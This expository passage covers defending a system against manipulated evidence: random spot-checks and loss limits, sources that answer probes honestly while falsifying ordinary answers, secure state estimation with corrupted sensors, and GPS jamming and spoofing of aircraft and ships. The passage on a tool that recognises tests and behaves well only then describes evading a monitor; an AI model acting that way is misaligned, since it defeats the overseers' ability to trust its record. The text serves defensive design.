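Limiting how much the system risks on any unchecked answer, even from a source with a good record, protects it against a single large betrayal. Suppose the system checks a random 5% of answers before using them and drops the source after the first false one it finds. If the source can't tell which answers the system will check, an average of 19 lies get through before the system catches one, however the source spaces them. If the limit is $100 per answer, the expected loss is at most 19 × $100, or $1,900. Checking 20% of answers would cut that to $400 but take four times as many checks.

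Under this rule, the $50,000 purchase always needs a check, even if the tool has a perfect record. This adds little work when large purchases are rare. Permanently dropping a source after one error is more wasteful because it would eventually exclude most honest tools. Lowering the tool's limit and checking more of its answers until the cause of the error is clear would often be better.

A source can also behave well only when it is tested. Suppose a tool falsifies 10% of its ordinary answers but recognises 90% of probes and answers those correctly. Only 1% of its probe answers will be false, so the probes understate its error rate by a factor of ten. ProbeID keeps its choice of probes secret, but this helps only if the probes also resemble ordinary calls.

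A safer method is to audit real calls, choosing which ones only after the answers have arrived, when the source can no longer change them. The system can then compare the error rate on audited calls with the rate on probes. If it found no errors in 300 probes but 12 in 300 audited calls, it would have strong reason to be suspicious, though the real calls may just be harder. An audit usually takes more work than a probe because the system has to find a reference to check the answer against, and nobody has prepared one.

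Reliability records don't help if a source can abandon a bad reputation and return under a new name. The system should therefore limit how much it relies on new sources at first, although this also delays its full use of good ones.

### How many corrupted sensors a system can tolerate

An attacker who controls several sources can make them all report the same false value. In *Secure estimation and control for cyber-physical systems under adversarial attacks*, Fawzi, Tabuada and Diggavi (2012) worked out how many corrupted sensors a system can tolerate and still recover its true state exactly, which is always fewer than half of its sensors.

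If four thermometers in the same bath read 20, 20, 20 and 35 °C and at most one is corrupted, the bath must be at 20 °C. If they read 20, 20, 35 and 35 °C, either pair could be corrupted, and no calculation can determine which. It takes at least three thermometers to tolerate one corrupted one, and at least five to tolerate two.

A system can tolerate q corrupted sensors if and only if any difference between two possible states would change the readings of more than 2q sensors. The total number of sensors isn't enough to go by, because some may not respond to the quantity in doubt. Suppose a robot has three position sensors and two speed sensors. At a single moment, only the two speed sensors respond to a difference in speed, so if one is corrupted, the robot can't tell which. One step later, the difference in speed has also produced a difference in position, so all five sensors respond.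 A difference in position alone still affects only three, so the robot can tolerate one corrupted sensor of either kind but not two.

Fawzi and colleagues prove that almost all linear systems can tolerate the highest possible number of manipulated sensors, which is two out of five. The robot tolerates fewer because each of its sensors measures only one quantity, which is common in practice.

These results assume that the system has an exact linear model of how its state changes, that the sensors have no noise, and that the attacker controls the same sensors throughout. The false readings can take any value. With noisy sensors, exact recovery is impossible because small falsifications can't be distinguished from noise. *Secure State Estimation* (2015) is one of the later papers on this problem.

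Finding the corrupted sensors can also be slow. The best method looks for the smallest set of sensors whose corruption would explain all the readings. This problem is NP-hard, so no known method solves it quickly for every large system. Fawzi and colleagues therefore propose minimizing the total size of the discrepancies between the readings and the estimate, which a computer can do efficiently. If three thermometers read 20, 20 and 35 °C, this gives the median, 20 °C, whereas averaging would give 25 °C.

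The faster method can tolerate fewer corrupted sensors. Suppose two sensors report x and a third reports 3x. When x is 10, an attacker changes the third reading from 30 to 60. The smallest-set method still gives 10, because that estimate requires only one sensor to be wrong. The faster method gives 20, because that estimate leaves a total discrepancy of 20, 10 on each honest sensor, while an estimate of 10 leaves a discrepancy of 30 on the third.

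When evidence may be manipulated, tools and websites count as separate sources only if separate parties control them. If a system counts five data services with the same owner as five sources, they could outvote two honest ones.

### False satellite signals

Interference with satellite navigation systems (GNSS), such as GPS, is the most widespread current case of manipulated sensor data. Jamming drowns the satellites' signals in noise, so the receiver usually loses its position and the failure is obvious. Spoofing replaces the real signals with false ones, and the receiver may then report a wrong position with no warning. Much of the interference with airliners comes from military activity that isn't aimed at them, but their receivers still pick up the false signals.

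The International Air Transport Association (IATA, 2026) says that reported spoofing incidents rose by 193% between 2023 and 2025, and reported jamming by 67%. Part of the increase may come from better reporting. Murphy (2026), in *GNSS RFI*, gives figures from automatic monitoring on 886 Boeing aircraft between June 2024 and May 2025. About 30% of flights (90,532 of 305,510) had GPS problems. Of the affected flights, 72% lost GPS, 19% had position errors and 9% had date or time errors. Position, date or time errors therefore occurred on about 8% of all flights. The monitored aircraft were mostly long-range 777s, so these shares may differ for other fleets.

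At sea, interference has been heaviest around the Strait of Hormuz since the war with Iran began in February 2026. *Electronic Fog of War* (Schuler, 2026) cites an official count of more than 600 disruptions in 24 hours that March. An expert told a UK parliamentary hearing that jamming affected 970 ships a day in the strait in June (The National, *Ship captains told to refresh navigation skills as Iran steps up jamming*, 2026). The 970 probably includes ships waiting nearby, because figures from UKMTO, a British office that collects reports from merchant ships, imply only about 20 recorded transits a day around that time (*Voluntary Reporting Area Overview*, 2026). UKMTO said in August that reports of interference were below their March peak. In late September, the Joint Maritime Information Center (JMIC, 2026) still described interference in the Gulf as recurring.

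A receiver's own consistency check has the same weakness as the grid operator's. The receiver has four unknowns, its three coordinates and its clock error, so signals from four satellites are enough to calculate a position and any others provide a check. This check finds one faulty satellite among several good ones. However, one transmitter can imitate all the satellites, so their signals don't count as independent sources. If the imitation is consistent, every signal fits the same false position and the residuals stay small. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA, 2015) called the standard check "only partially effective against GPS spoofing".

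Aircraft also compare GPS with other instruments, but Murphy writes that these comparisons were "designed for signal failures" and that nobody has quantified how well they work against spoofing. Many functions take the time from GPS without any comparison. Several instruments can agree on a false position or time because they all got it from the same receiver.

The useful comparisons are with instruments that don't depend on satellites:

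| Check | What reveals false signals | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Inertial navigation, which tracks motion from accelerometers and gyroscopes | A sudden jump that the aircraft didn't make | Its own error grows with time |
| Ground radio beacons | A different position | Needs beacons within range |
| An ordinary watch | A jump in the aircraft's clock | Misses a false position with the right time |
| Airspeed | A ground speed that no likely wind could explain | Too rough for small errors |
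| A ship's compass heading | A track in a direction the ship isn't pointing | Currents also cause small differences |
| Radar and visual bearings | A coastline or buoy in the wrong place | Needs visible landmarks and more work from the crew |

The GPS Spoofing Workgroup (2024) recommends regularly comparing GPS readings with a watch, ground beacons and a separate GPS receiver shielded from the horizon. In March 2026, ships near the United Arab Emirates appeared to be sailing in straight lines towards Hormuz, but Schuler reports that the tracks didn't match the headings the ships were transmitting, which exposed the spoofing.

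Each comparison needs a threshold, which again means trading missed attacks against false alarms. Suppose an inertial system can drift by up to 2 nautical miles an hour. An hour after its last good position, a disagreement of 10 miles clearly indicates a problem, but 1 mile could be ordinary drift. A lower threshold would catch smaller deceptions but also flag many healthy flights. A false position that moves away from the true one slowly enough could stay under even the lower threshold, at least for a while. The inertial system must also run without GPS corrections, or the false position will gradually introduce errors into its own estimate.

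False alarms have already become a safety problem. A false position can trigger an aircraft's warning to pull up when the ground is far below. Hunt (2026) reports in *How electronic warfare is sowing confusion in cockpits* that the head of the international pilots' association fears pilots will stop trusting such warnings, and one pilot said that crews sometimes have to switch them off, which also removes protection against real terrain. Franklin (2026) adds in *GNSS Jamming and Spoofing* that crews may not know at first whether they face interference or a technical fault, and that checking several sources quickly increases their workload.

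Digital signatures could let a receiver reject forged messages, and Galileo, the European satellite system, has a service that uses them. But signatures don't prevent jamming, and a transmitter that rebroadcasts genuine signals with a delay may still make the receiver calculate a false position. New antennas can suppress signals from suspicious directions, but Murphy notes that protecting the integrity of the position while such an antenna is active remains a major issue. He expects aircraft to still need other sources of position and time.

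The effects of GPS spoofing can persist after the false signals stop, according to an FAA guide quoted in the RNT Foundation's *Updated GNSS Interference Resource Guide* (2026). In Boeing's data, receivers recovered from position errors 88% of the time and from date or time errors 77% of the time. After an aircraft leaves the affected area, its navigation system should therefore not use the satellite position until it has agreed with an independent source for some time. Until then, the aircraft has to rely on inertial navigation and ground beacons, which may be less accurate and may rule out some approaches to a runway.
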